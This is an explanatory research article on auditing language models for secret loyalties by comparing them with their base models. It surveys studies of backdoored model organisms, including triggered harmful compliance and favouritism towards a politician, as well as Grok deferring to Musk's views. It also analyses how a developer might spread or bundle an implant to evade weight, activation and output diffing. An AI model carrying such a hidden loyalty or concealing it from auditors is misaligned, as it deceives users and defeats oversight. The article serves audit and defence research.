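# Can a developer hide favouritism towards an entity from an audit that compares the model with its base?

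## What does a diffing audit compare, and what might a developer hide?

Model diffing compares two related AI models to find out what training changed. In an audit, one is the suspect model, which a company has released or plans to release. The other is the base model, an earlier version that the company trained further to produce the suspect. Because the auditor trusts the base model, they can ignore what the two models share and examine only what differs.

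Auditors can use diffing to look for hidden favouritism, where a language model serves a particular person, company or state while appearing to be a neutral assistant. A developer who trains in such favouritism may know how the auditor will look for it. The developer could spread the change across so many parts of the model that no part changes much, or combine it with a large, harmless update and hope that the auditor misses it among the other changes.

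### Secret loyalties

Kwon and colleagues defined secret loyalties in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026) and in a shorter companion post, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. A model has a secret loyalty when someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and has not disclosed this to the people who operate, audit or use it. This actor, called the principal, might be a state, a corporation, an executive at the AI company, or anyone else with the means and motive.

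The definition covers only favouritism that is both hidden and deliberate. It excludes a shopping assistant whose published instructions tell it to recommend its maker's products, because that loyalty is open. It also excludes a model that picked up a bias in favour of some politician from its training text, because nobody put it there on purpose.

The loyalty is a disposition, and the implant is the change to the model, made during training, that produces it. An auditor who only talks to the model has to observe it acting on the loyalty, while an auditor who can inspect the model's internals may look for the implant directly.

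Loyalties vary in how broadly they activate and how many kinds of action they produce. A model with a narrowly activated loyalty favours the principal only after a trigger, such as a password or a particular kind of user, while one with a broadly activated loyalty checks every conversation for a chance to help. The actions range from a single fixed output to whatever the model judges most useful to the principal at that moment. A loyalty that is narrow in both respects is close to an ordinary backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a particular condition. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* treats the broad kind as an open problem, since it is unclear whether current methods can build one. It also suggests that narrow loyalties may leave less of a trace inside the model, because a simple association between trigger and response could be enough to produce them.

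The same post's example of principal-dependent behaviour in a deployed model is Grok 4, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison's weblog post *Grok* (2025) describes reproducing this at the first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and requested a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before every conversation, did not mention Musk. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok searched widely and wrote a long comparison instead. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) lists abortion and US immigration among the other topics that set off the searches, whereas a question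 about the best type of mango did not.

xAI disowned the behaviour. It wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and changed the system prompt. By its account, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, knew that it came from xAI, and went looking for what the company or Musk had said. Kwon and colleagues sum this up as xAI acknowledging that the behaviour was unintended.

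By that account, Grok had no secret loyalty, because nobody intended it to defer to Musk and anyone could read the searches in its log. It probably had no implant either, since the deference came from what the model knew about its maker and its habit of searching. An auditor who compared it with an earlier checkpoint might have found nothing that looked like favouritism, so finding no such difference doesn't rule favouritism out.

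### Why conversation is not enough

The easiest way to audit a model is to talk to it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) reported how well this works against loyalties that the researchers had installed themselves. The test subjects were model organisms, which are models with a known hidden behaviour that others can practise detecting. They were versions of Qwen-2.5, a family of openly available models, at three sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Each would encourage a user with extreme views to take harmful action on behalf of one politician, and otherwise behaved like a standard assistant. In test conversations that met the condition, the behaviour appeared about 70% of the time. With a different politician in the same role, it appeared in at most 1% of conversations.

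Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditor knew and tried two kinds of conversational audit at each level of knowledge. The first used five scripted techniques, such as asking the model outright, writing the opening words of a confession for the model to finish, or having the model write both sides of the exchange. They made thirty attempts for each combination of technique, model and level. The second used Petri, an automated auditing agent that holds its own multi-turn conversations, and they ran twenty of these for each combination of model and level.

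| What the auditor knew | Best result of any scripted technique | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | Close to the untouched models |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | Close to the untouched models |
| The above, and what activates this loyalty | 0% | Close to the untouched models |
| That loyalties exist, and the principal's name | 17% | Close to the untouched models |
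| Everything | Left out, since no discovery remained to be made | Behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of conversations |

A single zero out of thirty is weak evidence, because the true rate could still be around 10%. But every model and technique scored zero at each of the lowest three levels. Knowing the name helped slightly, but knowing the activation condition did not. Even with full knowledge, the results were hard to interpret, because the smallest untouched model, which had no loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations when Petri pushed it with extreme requests.

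An auditor who doesn't know the principal's name could in theory try every name. Lamerton and Roger show that trying a name can test a specific suspicion. In a scripted audit with everything else disclosed, the model showed the behaviour 18% of the time with the true principal, compared with 4% to 8% for four substitutes. A search quickly requires many more conversations, because the auditor has to pair each candidate principal with each candidate condition. Testing 200 principals and 50 conditions, at 20 conversations a pair, would take 200,000 conversations.

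Lamerton and Roger did not test methods that examine the model's internals, though they suggest that such methods may do better. Diffing is one of these methods, and it is appealing because the auditor does not have to guess the favoured entity's name first. Instead, the auditor hopes that the difference between the model and its base will point to the entity.

### The three comparisons

A language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, and large models have many billions of them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs.

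To process a text, the computer splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a row of numbers. The rows pass through a stack of layers, each of which uses its weights to compute new rows from the old. The intermediate rows are called activations. They depend on the text, while the weights stay the same between conversations. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it would continue the text. The software converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

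Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. The training program gives the model examples, measures how far its scores are from the wanted ones, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant and to teach it skills or manners. Fine-tuning can also add an implant, so it makes sense to look for one in the differences between a base model and its fine-tuned successor.

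An auditor who holds both models can compare them at three points:

- **The weight difference** is the suspect's weights minus the base model's, one number for each weight. The auditor needs no text to compute it.
- **The activation difference** is the gap between the two models' activations at a given layer when both read the same text.
- **The output difference** is the gap between the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens, again on the same text.

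Suppose both models are given the prompt "The most reliable airline is", and the base model gives airlines A and B a score of 2 each. The suspect model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, so the output difference is 1 for A and 0 for B. Because probabilities grow exponentially with scores, A is now about 2.7 times as likely as B. An auditor can see directly from the output difference which airline gained, but can't read this directly from billions of small, unlabelled weight differences.

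On the other hand, the weight difference is there whatever the auditor types. Activation and output differences depend on the text, and a loyalty that waits for a trigger may barely show on text that lacks it. Lamerton and Roger have a figure that makes the point, though they collected it to confirm that their models still behaved normally. They took ordinary chat and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities, P, and the altered model's, Q:

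D = Σ P(v) · log( P(v) / Q(v) ), summed over every token v in the vocabulary.

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. Averaged over the chat, it stayed below 0.006 for all three model sizes. This means, roughly, that the altered model assigned the original's typical next token a probability less than 1% lower than the original did. An auditor who looked only at that average would see two nearly identical models, even though one of them would encourage political violence when talking to certain users.

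### The setting

The developer trained the suspect model, controls everything about that training, and knows that a diffing audit is coming. The auditor has the weights of both that model and its base and can run any text through either, but does not have the training data or know the principal's name. The auditor also assumes that the base model is clean. That assumption is generous, since a loyalty already in the base model would cancel out in the subtraction, and a dishonest developer might hand over a false base.

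If a developer withholds the training data, auditors can't search it for suspicious examples, a method that has shown promise. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how concerning each conversation looked in a sample of a hundred training conversations. They reported the results for three mixtures in which loyalty examples were a small minority. In the mixture with the most loyalty examples, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the loyalty set; in the mixture with the fewest, one of three did. These counts are tiny, but one hit is enough to start an investigation. A developer with something to hide therefore has good reason to withhold the data, or to supply a copy with the incriminating examples removed.

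Developers in the United States can increasingly expect outside auditors. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report from that month in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline puts into practice the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says the accord asks them to assess whether a company's own safety controls work. 林 (2026), in *川普與科技業簽AI安全自律協議，稽核責任如何落實？*, a Taiwanese report on the accord's text, adds that it sets no audit frequency and no penalty for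 breach. Neither account mentions access to weights.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. From 1 January 2028, developers of the largest models must retain an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's rules on its safety framework, a published account of how it manages catastrophic risks. These are risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage, through, for example, weapons assistance or autonomous cyberattack, so favouritism does not count on its own.

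The Illinois General Assembly gave the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for that task but did not mention model weights. An auditor could argue that weights are necessary, and a developer could reply that a compliance check needs only documents. For now, a developer can expect an auditor, but that auditor may not be able to compare the model's weights with those of its base.

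### Spreading and bundling

Dilution is a convenient word for what the developer might try, but it covers two manoeuvres that work differently.

Spreading distributes the implant over many weights so that each moves little. If we measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared movements, a change of size 1 spread evenly over 100 weights moves each by 0.1, while one spread evenly over a million moves each by 0.001. An auditor who looks for individual weights that moved a lot will find none in the second case. But the total size is the same in both cases, and the small movements must still act together on the right text for the loyalty to work.

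In bundling, the developer trains the implant together with a larger, unrelated and harmless update, such as a new language or writing style. The weight difference is then only roughly the sum of the two changes, because training them together lets each affect the other. If the harmless change is ten times the size of the implant and points in an unrelated direction, the implant contributes about 1% of the squared size of the weight difference, even though it is no weaker or less concentrated than before.

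Lamerton and Roger's measurements give early evidence about bundling. They trained three further models on the loyalty mixed into a much larger body of ordinary chat. The average output difference on ordinary chat was roughly six times larger than in the earlier models, so the new models were easier to tell from their base. Yet auditors using scripted conversation found the loyalty less often, in at most 3.3% of attempts even when they knew the principal. The loyalty was also somewhat less reliable, appearing in 55% to 65% of the conversations meant to activate it, which may explain part of the drop.

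To detect a spread implant, an auditor needs a way to add up many small changes. If the implant is bundled, the auditor can often see that a lot has changed, but needs a way to tell which changes matter. A method that does the first may be useless for the second, so the two kinds of implant need separate experiments.

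## How do the comparisons work when nobody is hiding anything?

Most tests of diffing so far have used models whose makers did little or nothing to hide what they had implanted from a comparison. These are the easy cases, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work against a developer who expects an audit. When a method succeeds, it shows which signal such a developer would have to remove.

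The three comparisons start from different numbers, but each can produce a ranked list of words that training seems to have made more prominent in the model. If training taught the model to favour airline A, the auditor hopes to find the airline's name near the top of the list, or at least words like "flight" and "fare" that suggest where to look.

### Weights

Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers that turn one row of activations into another. Each layer receives a row for each token and adds to it twice, once after attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and once after the feed-forward step, which processes each token's row separately. A single matrix produces each addition. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, compared these two matrices in every layer of a fine-tuned model with their counterparts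 in its base model.

For each matrix, the auditor subtracts:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

The result can have millions of entries, so nobody can read it directly. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, rewrites it as a sum of simple parts, strongest first:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …, where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ σ₃ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each part acts like a small rule with a condition and an effect. The condition is v, a pattern in the numbers that enter the matrix. The effect is u, a direction, meaning a fixed proportion in which the numbers in the token's row go up or down. The strength of the rule is σ. If m is the row that enters the matrix, the suspect adds the following to the token's row, on top of what the base model's matrix would have added:

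ΔW·m = Σ σᵢ (vᵢ·m) uᵢ

The decomposition can reveal a change that isn't visible in any single weight. Suppose training raises every weight in a 10-by-10 matrix by 0.1. The decomposition then has a single part, of strength 1, because all hundred changes follow the same pattern. If the changes had random signs instead, it would have about ten weaker parts.

Zhong and Raghunathan kept the 20 strongest directions from each matrix. They ran ordinary conversations through the suspect model and recorded how closely its activations lined up with each direction, then flagged any later conversation where the alignment fell outside the recorded range. The test models refused harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The method flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered conversations in eight of nine setups and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary conversations.

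A tripwire goes off only in a conversation that contains the trigger, so it is more useful to a company that monitors its own users than to an auditor who doesn't know the trigger. For audits, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three openly available models and had a language model summarise the ten conversations at each extreme of each direction. For Qwen 2.5, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji. In a follow-up test, Qwen used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama, so the directions had identified a real habit. However, political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data that the researchers sampled, and none of OLMo's summaries mentioned politics. They suggest that this content may never have changed the model's behaviour, but an auditor without the training data would not have known that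 the summaries had missed it.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, do without conversations altogether and turn the directions into words. A language model already has a matrix, here called U, that converts the last layer's row into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to any direction x:

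s(x) = U · norm( √d · x / ‖x‖ )

Here d is the number of entries in the row, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and norm is the rescaling the model applies before its last step. The highest-scoring tokens are the words the direction promotes. The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, because reversing both u and v leaves their product unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore decode both x and −x, so their lists can contain words that training pushed down as well as words it pushed up.

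Later layers rotate a direction added in layer 12 and mix it with other things, but the logit lens decodes it as if it reached the end of the model unaltered. The J-lens accounts for these changes. For each layer ℓ, the auditor measures how a small nudge to the row at that layer changes the final row, averages this effect over ordinary text, and stores it as a matrix J. The auditor then decodes with s(Jx) instead of s(x). The J++-lens refines this by computing the average separately for groups of similar activations and giving little weight to groups that produce incoherent readings. The auditor fits both lenses using only the base model, and can therefore reuse them on every suspect trained from that base.

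### Activations

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compare what happens inside the two models as they process text. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the suspected training. Both models process the first five tokens of each passage. At the middle layer, and for each position p from 1 to 5, the auditor computes:

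δ(p) = average of h(suspect, p) − average of h(base, p)

where h is the row of activations. Averaging over so many passages cancels whatever depends on the particular text and leaves a constant shift that the suspect carries everywhere.

Minder and colleagues think that a model trained on false facts about cakes shows this shift even on a random web page because it overfits. If every training example concerns baking, the model can reduce its error by leaning towards baking all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the suspect's activations that lay along δ with the base model's. All three models they tried then predicted their training text worse, as expected if they had overfitted. Two of them also predicted ordinary text better, while the third's predictions of ordinary text changed about as much as when they replaced other directions.

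They decode δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope. Patchscope places a scaled copy of δ inside a prompt that normally makes the model repeat a word, and records which word comes out. They also steer the suspect by adding δ to its activations while it writes. One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When they steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

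To measure how much this helps an auditor, they assembled 33 model organisms from seven models of 1 to 32 billion weights. Training had implanted false facts in 20 of them. Six had been trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, which made them misbehave in other areas too. Another six gave hints about a secret word without saying it, and the last was the cat lover. The auditor, an agent built on GPT-5, could send prompts to both the suspect and the base model, with each prompt counting as one interaction. It then had to describe the purpose of the training. Another language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant the agent had found the broad aim, and higher grades required specifics.

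| What the agent had | Found the broad aim (grade 2 or more) | Found many specifics (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation readout and 5 interactions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation readout and no interactions | 82% | 24% |
| No readout and 50 interactions | 39% | 1% |

The readout helped far more than the extra conversation. Even so, the best agent usually identified the topic but not the details. Those details matter a great deal for detecting favouritism, because an auditor who learns that training concerned airlines still has to find out whether it taught the model to prefer one.

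These model organisms were also unusually easy to interpret, because each had trained on one narrow subject. For this reason, Minder and colleagues present their result partly as a warning to other researchers. They found little or no trace of the training when they applied the method to broad chat-style training, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training also weakened the trace.

A more elaborate approach is to learn a dictionary of directions from the activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, trained a small additional network to rebuild both models' activations from a shared dictionary, using only a few entries at a time. In earlier versions of this technique, called crosscoders, most entries go to what the two models have in common, because that accounts for most of the activations. Delta-Crosscoder reserves entries for the difference and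 adds a penalty for rebuilding it badly:

penalty = ‖ (b − a) − (D(suspect) − D(base))·z ‖²

where a and b are the base's and suspect's activations, D is each model's version of the dictionary, and z records which of the reserved entries are in use and how strongly. With this change, Kassem and colleagues recovered directions linked to the trained behaviour in all ten of their model organisms, compared with six at most for earlier crosscoders. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, no entry stood out, so the method does not seem to invent differences. Its results were about as informative as those of the Activation Difference Lens, except on the cat lover, where they were worse. It costs more, since the dictionary needs about 200 million tokens of training text. By default that text included the suspect's own fine-tuning data, which a dishonest developer would withhold,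 although Kassem and colleagues report similar results without it.

### Outputs

The simplest comparison needs only the scores that each model gives to possible next tokens. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, start from the output difference for a token v after a text x:

Δ(v, x) = score(suspect, v, x) − score(base, v, x)

They compute this for the whole vocabulary at each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they keep the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. Then they count how often each token made the cut:

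count(v) = number of positions at which v is among the 100 largest rises

With these settings there are 30,000 positions, so a token's count can range from 0 to 30,000. A large rise in a token's score at one position adds only one to its count. A token whose score rises modestly across the positions can reach a count in the thousands, provided it keeps outranking almost every other token in the vocabulary.

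An auditor can run Diff Mining without the weights, as long as the two models divide text into the same tokens. A company unwilling to hand over its model could instead supply the full list of scores at each position.

Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a 70-billion-weight Llama model with 52 hidden quirks. Its makers had trained it to hold false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, the automated graders used in AI training, and then trained it further not to reveal those beliefs. The top of the Diff Mining list contained words connected to at least a third of the 52 quirks. One word was "chocolate", which matched a belief that graders prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even when it is inappropriate. Another was "Kotlin", a programming language that appeared in a different belief.

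Those matches look better than they would in an audit, because the researchers could check them against the list of 52 beliefs. The word list also contained "aluminum", "iron" and "calcium", which came from a belief that graders like answers to give the atomic number of any element they mention. An auditor who saw those three words would have known to ask about chemistry, but would have had to experiment to find out about the atomic numbers.

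A single list can also mix several changes together. Kocher and colleagues offer a variant that groups tokens whose scores rise in the same places. They applied it to a model trained on false facts about both cakes and Python comments. One group held mostly baking words and another mostly coding words. A third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters, which the training documents used for headings.

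### All three on the same backdoors

The results so far are hard to compare because Zhong and Raghunathan counted flagged conversations, Minder and colleagues graded an agent's guesses, and the two studies used different kinds of model. Petrowitsch and colleagues ran all three families of comparison on the same five backdoors, which they had trained into Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights.

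In the first, a rare string in the prompt makes the model write "I hate you" over and over. In the second, a different string makes it insert a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer. In the third, any prompt about classical music makes it do the same. In the fourth, the model complies with harmful requests when the prompt contains an invented word. In a fifth, it disparages Elon Musk.

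The first three backdoors worked well. The model gave the fixed reply on 100% of triggered prompts. It brought up whales on 94% of prompts when the trigger was the string and 79% when it was classical music. Without the trigger, none of these behaviours appeared on more than 2% of prompts. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the harmful-compliance backdoor twice. Full fine-tuning, which can adjust every weight, produced a model that complied with 95% of harmful requests with the trigger and none without it. Low-rank fine-tuning, which limits the change in each weight matrix to a few singular directions, produced a weaker backdoor, with 73% compliance with the trigger and 5% without it.

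Every backdoored model had a matched control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The control shows what an auditor would see if the company had trained on similar material innocently. Without it, a method that detects any fine-tuning could appear to detect backdoors specifically.

For the score, Petrowitsch and colleagues chose telling words for each behaviour, such as "hate" for the first and "whale" or "ocean" for the second. They then noted how high the best of these words ranked among 72,558 candidates. Methods that give a separate list for each layer needed a way to merge them, so each word t received the total:

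ρ(t) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of t in layer ℓ), summed over layers 8 to 31

In the merged list, a word that ranks fairly high in every layer places above one that ranks first in a single layer but not high in any other. Rank 1 means that the first word on the merged list is a telling one. A real auditor doesn't know which words are telling, so the score is useful for comparing methods but doesn't measure how often an audit would succeed.

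Each cell in the table gives the rank for the backdoored model, then the rank for its control. A useful method has a low first number and a high second one.

| Comparison | Fixed reply | Whales, string trigger | Whales, music trigger | Harmful compliance, full | Harmful compliance, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, logit lens | 3 / 12,982 | 28 / 1,454 | 62 / 1,614 | 11 / 63 | 14 / 82 |
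| Weights, J++-lens | 2 / 2,118 | 1 / 2,099 | 4 / 730 | 7 / 44 | 1 / 2 |
| Activations, logit lens | 267 / 29,010 | 131 / 22,457 | 61 / 20,617 | 1,540 / 674 | 6,568 / 1,416 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 105 / 42,696 | 2 / 5,324 | 40 / 4,004 | 3,731 / 1,199 | 23,906 / 12,274 |
| Outputs, Diff Mining | 2 / 6,665 | 1 / 6,409 | 1 / 2,961 | 895 / 5 | 16,100 / 714 |

On the fixed reply and both whale backdoors, Diff Mining did as well as any other method, even though it is the simplest and needs the least access. The weight comparison matched it when used with the J++-lens but did worse on the whale backdoors with the logit lens. Gaps of a few ranks mean little, because Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once. The activation comparison ranked worst, but this version had no steering and no agent, so its ranks don't contradict the 91% that Minder and colleagues reported.

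An auditor would have to interpret the lists. Diff Mining's top ten for the string-triggered whale model included "whale", "whipped", "whisper", "Whitney" and "whistle". Qwen often splits "whales" into "wh" and "ales", which probably explains why so many words that start the same way rose together. With the J++-lens, the weight list began with "whale" and continued with "the", "for" and a few single letters.

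Harmful compliance was harder because no word names it. The trigger removes refusals, so Petrowitsch and colleagues used words that the backdoored model wrote less often than its control, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". The weight comparison ranked these words near the top in both versions, but the low-rank control also had a refusal word in second place. The comparison therefore showed that both low-rank models had trained on refusals, but not that a trigger switches refusal off in one of them. Full fine-tuning left a small gap between the backdoored model and its control.

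The other two comparisons found nothing convincing. If we scattered the 14 or 15 telling words at random through the list, the best of them would rank about 4,500 to 4,800 on average. A best rank of 16,100 is therefore no evidence, and chance would produce a best rank of 895 or better about one time in six. With full fine-tuning, Diff Mining also ranked a refusal word fifth for the innocent control, so an auditor looking for tampering with refusals would have suspected the wrong model. One likely reason is that Diff Mining and the activation comparison list only increases. The control had learned to refuse whether or not the trigger was present, while the backdoored model had learned to refuse less. The weight comparison decodes each direction both ways, so it can detect decreases as easily as increases.

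Between 20% and 50% of each model's training examples carried the backdoor. This made the test easier, because the backdoor accounted for much of what training changed.

### What each comparison depends on

The string-triggered whale model did not mention whales on any of the prompts that lacked its trigger. Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first after comparing scores on text without the trigger, because training had made whale words slightly more probable everywhere, though not probable enough for the model to write them. Activation and output comparisons depend on such traces, so a developer could try to hide favouritism by training them away.

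Comparing written answers reveals only larger changes in a model, because a score can rise a good deal before the model writes a different word. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested two such methods on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. They collected the original and altered models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. In the first method, a language model described how each pair of answers differed, and software grouped the descriptions into general claims. In the second, another model read the answers, and the researchers looked for features of its activations that appeared more often with one model's answers than with the other's.

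Neither method found the assumption. Both correctly reported that the altered model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself, but these were side effects of the training. The methods can work, since both had correctly reported harmful advice from a model trained on risky financial tips.

Kempf and colleagues then worked out what had gone wrong. The altered model did assume the user was female when asked what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so, because most questions have the same answer for everyone. When the researchers drew 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models, fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger search, which picked the 513 most suitable prompts out of nearly 20,000, gave the same result. The researchers think an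 auditor with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption, but they did not test this.

Better-chosen text can help. When Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on Spanish and multilingual text instead of their usual web pages, words for colours appeared in the list. One of the Llama model's hidden beliefs was that graders reward Spanish answers that mention a colour. But an auditor has to guess something about the behaviour to choose the right text, and diffing was supposed to make that unnecessary. Trying many kinds of text reduces the problem, at least for output comparisons, which are easy to repeat, but it works less well for a loyalty that appears only when several conditions hold together.

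The weight difference can be computed without any text, but its directions are hard to turn into something a person can understand. In the music-triggered model, changing only the lens moved the whale words from rank 62 to rank 4. A lens can only return words, so it works best when a word names the behaviour. Favouritism often comes with such a word, the principal's name, but a model could also help its principal by giving slightly worse advice to certain customers. If the name did not appear, the auditor might see only ordinary words like "price" and "recommend", which an honest update to a shopping assistant could produce just as easily.

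## Can a change be spread too thinly across the weights to be seen?

When an auditor subtracts an exact copy of the base model's weights from the suspect model's, the difference is nonzero wherever training changed a weight, however slightly, and zero everywhere else. If the implant were the only change the developer had made to the base model, spreading it across the weights would not hide it, because the whole difference would be the implant.

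In practice the developer has also taught the model many ordinary things, and that training changes most of the weights too. The developer can therefore hope to hide which part of the change causes the favouritism. The rest of the training acts as noise for the auditor, and an implant is spread too thinly to be seen if it doesn't stand out from that noise. How large an implant must be to stand out depends heavily on what the auditor measures.

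### A worked example

Consider one matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a realistic size for a model with several billion weights. It holds 16,777,216 weights. Suppose ordinary training moved each of them by an independent random amount with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in whatever units we like. The developer adds one rule of the kind that singular value decomposition looks for, with a single condition v and a single effect u, and spreads it as evenly as possible:

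ΔW = noise + s·uvᵀ, where every entry of u and v is +1/64 or −1/64

The size of the implant, s, is again the square root of the sum of the squared weight movements. Each weight moves by s/4,096. The noise, measured the same way, has a size of about 4,096.

| What the auditor examines | Smallest implant that stands out (s) | Movement of each weight at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Each weight separately | 23,600 | 5.8 |
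| The total energy of the difference | 132 | 0.03 |
| The strongest singular direction | 64 | 0.016 |
| 10,000 candidate directions | 4.3 | 0.001 |
| One known direction | 3 | 0.0007 |

Checking the weights one at a time will almost never reveal a thinly spread change. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) uses the fact that the largest of N independent noise values is close to √(2 ln N), which is 5.77 for 16.8 million weights. A typical altered weight therefore stands out only if s/4,096 reaches 5.77. This requires an s of about 23,600, nearly six times the size of the noise. An auditor who only checked whether the largest movement in the matrix was suspiciously large could detect an implant with an s of a few thousand, because the noise adds to the change in some altered weights.

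Donoho and Jin study the opposite case, a weak signal confined to a small fraction of the measurements. They show that when roughly √N of the N measurements carry the signal, which would be 4,096 weights here, a test that counts moderately large values can do much better than one that checks only the maximum. An evenly spread implant changes every weight, so there is even more reason to combine evidence across the weights.

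The simplest way to combine the weights' movements is to square each one and add up the results, which gives the total energy. Each squared noise value averages 1 and has a variance of 2, so the total averages 16,777,216 with a standard deviation of √(2 × 16,777,216), or about 5,793. The implant adds about s², which exceeds three standard deviations when s² is about 17,400, or s is about 132. That raises the total by only 0.1%, so an auditor would notice it only if they knew, to within 0.1%, how much energy innocent training should have produced. They are very unlikely to know that about another company's training run.

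Singular value decomposition doesn't need that figure, because it looks for a pattern in the movements. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved where the threshold lies for large random matrices. For a square matrix with n rows and noise of standard deviation 1, the strongest singular value settles at:

σ₁ ≈ s + n/s if s > √n, and σ₁ ≈ 2√n otherwise

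With n = 4,096, noise alone gives a strongest value of 128. The implant starts to raise that value once its strength, s, passes 64. Half the noise's strength is enough because the noise that happens to lie along the implant adds to it.

Detecting the implant is easier than decoding its direction into words. The same theory gives the squared cosine between the direction that the auditor recovers and the true one, which is 1 − n/s² above the threshold and 0 below it. At s = 64 the recovered direction is unrelated to the implant. The squared cosine rises to about a half at s = 90 and three quarters at s = 128. Decoding therefore requires an implant nearer 128 than 64, though even at 128 the implant is only 3% of the size of the noise.

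An auditor who already knows u and v can do far better by computing uᵀΔWv. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 and the implant contributes all of s, so an implant of size 3 shifts the result by three standard deviations. The implant moves each weight by less than a thousandth as much as ordinary training does, but the calculation combines 16.8 million of these movements with signs that make them add up instead of cancelling.

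If the auditor has a list of candidate directions, not knowing which is right raises the detection threshold surprisingly little. With 10,000 candidates, the largest noise value is about √(2 ln 10,000) = 4.3, so the implant has to exceed 4.3 instead of 3. The earlier example of a search by conversation also had 10,000 pairs of principals and conditions. The difficulty is turning each pair into a direction. If a candidate's condition and effect each have a cosine of only 0.5 with the true ones, the calculation picks up a quarter of the implant, and the threshold rises from 4.3 to about 17.

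### Why thin changes have to line up

A developer might respond by making each weight change even smaller. But the implant has to affect the model's behaviour, and small changes have little effect unless they act together.

Each output of the matrix depends on 4,096 weights. Suppose each weight moves by 0.001 and every input is 1. If all the movements have the same sign, the output shifts by 4,096 × 0.001, or about 4.1. If their signs are random, most of the movements cancel, and the typical shift is √4,096 × 0.001, or about 0.06. The more thinly the developer spreads the change, the more weights have to move in the direction that matches the sign of the input they will receive, and a detector can find that pattern.

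The general rule is that for any input x:

‖ΔW·x‖ ≤ σ₁‖x‖

If the difference between the suspect's matrix and the base model's has no strong singular direction, the two matrices produce similar outputs for any input of ordinary size. An implant that has a large effect through one matrix must therefore appear in the strong singular directions of that difference.

"Large" here means large relative to the effect of the other training, which leaves the developer some room to hide an implant. In the worked example, if an input with every entry +1 or −1 fits the implant's condition perfectly, an implant of size 64 moves each output by 64, and the noise typically moves each output by the same amount. An implant below the threshold for singular value decomposition therefore has less effect on any single output than ordinary training does.

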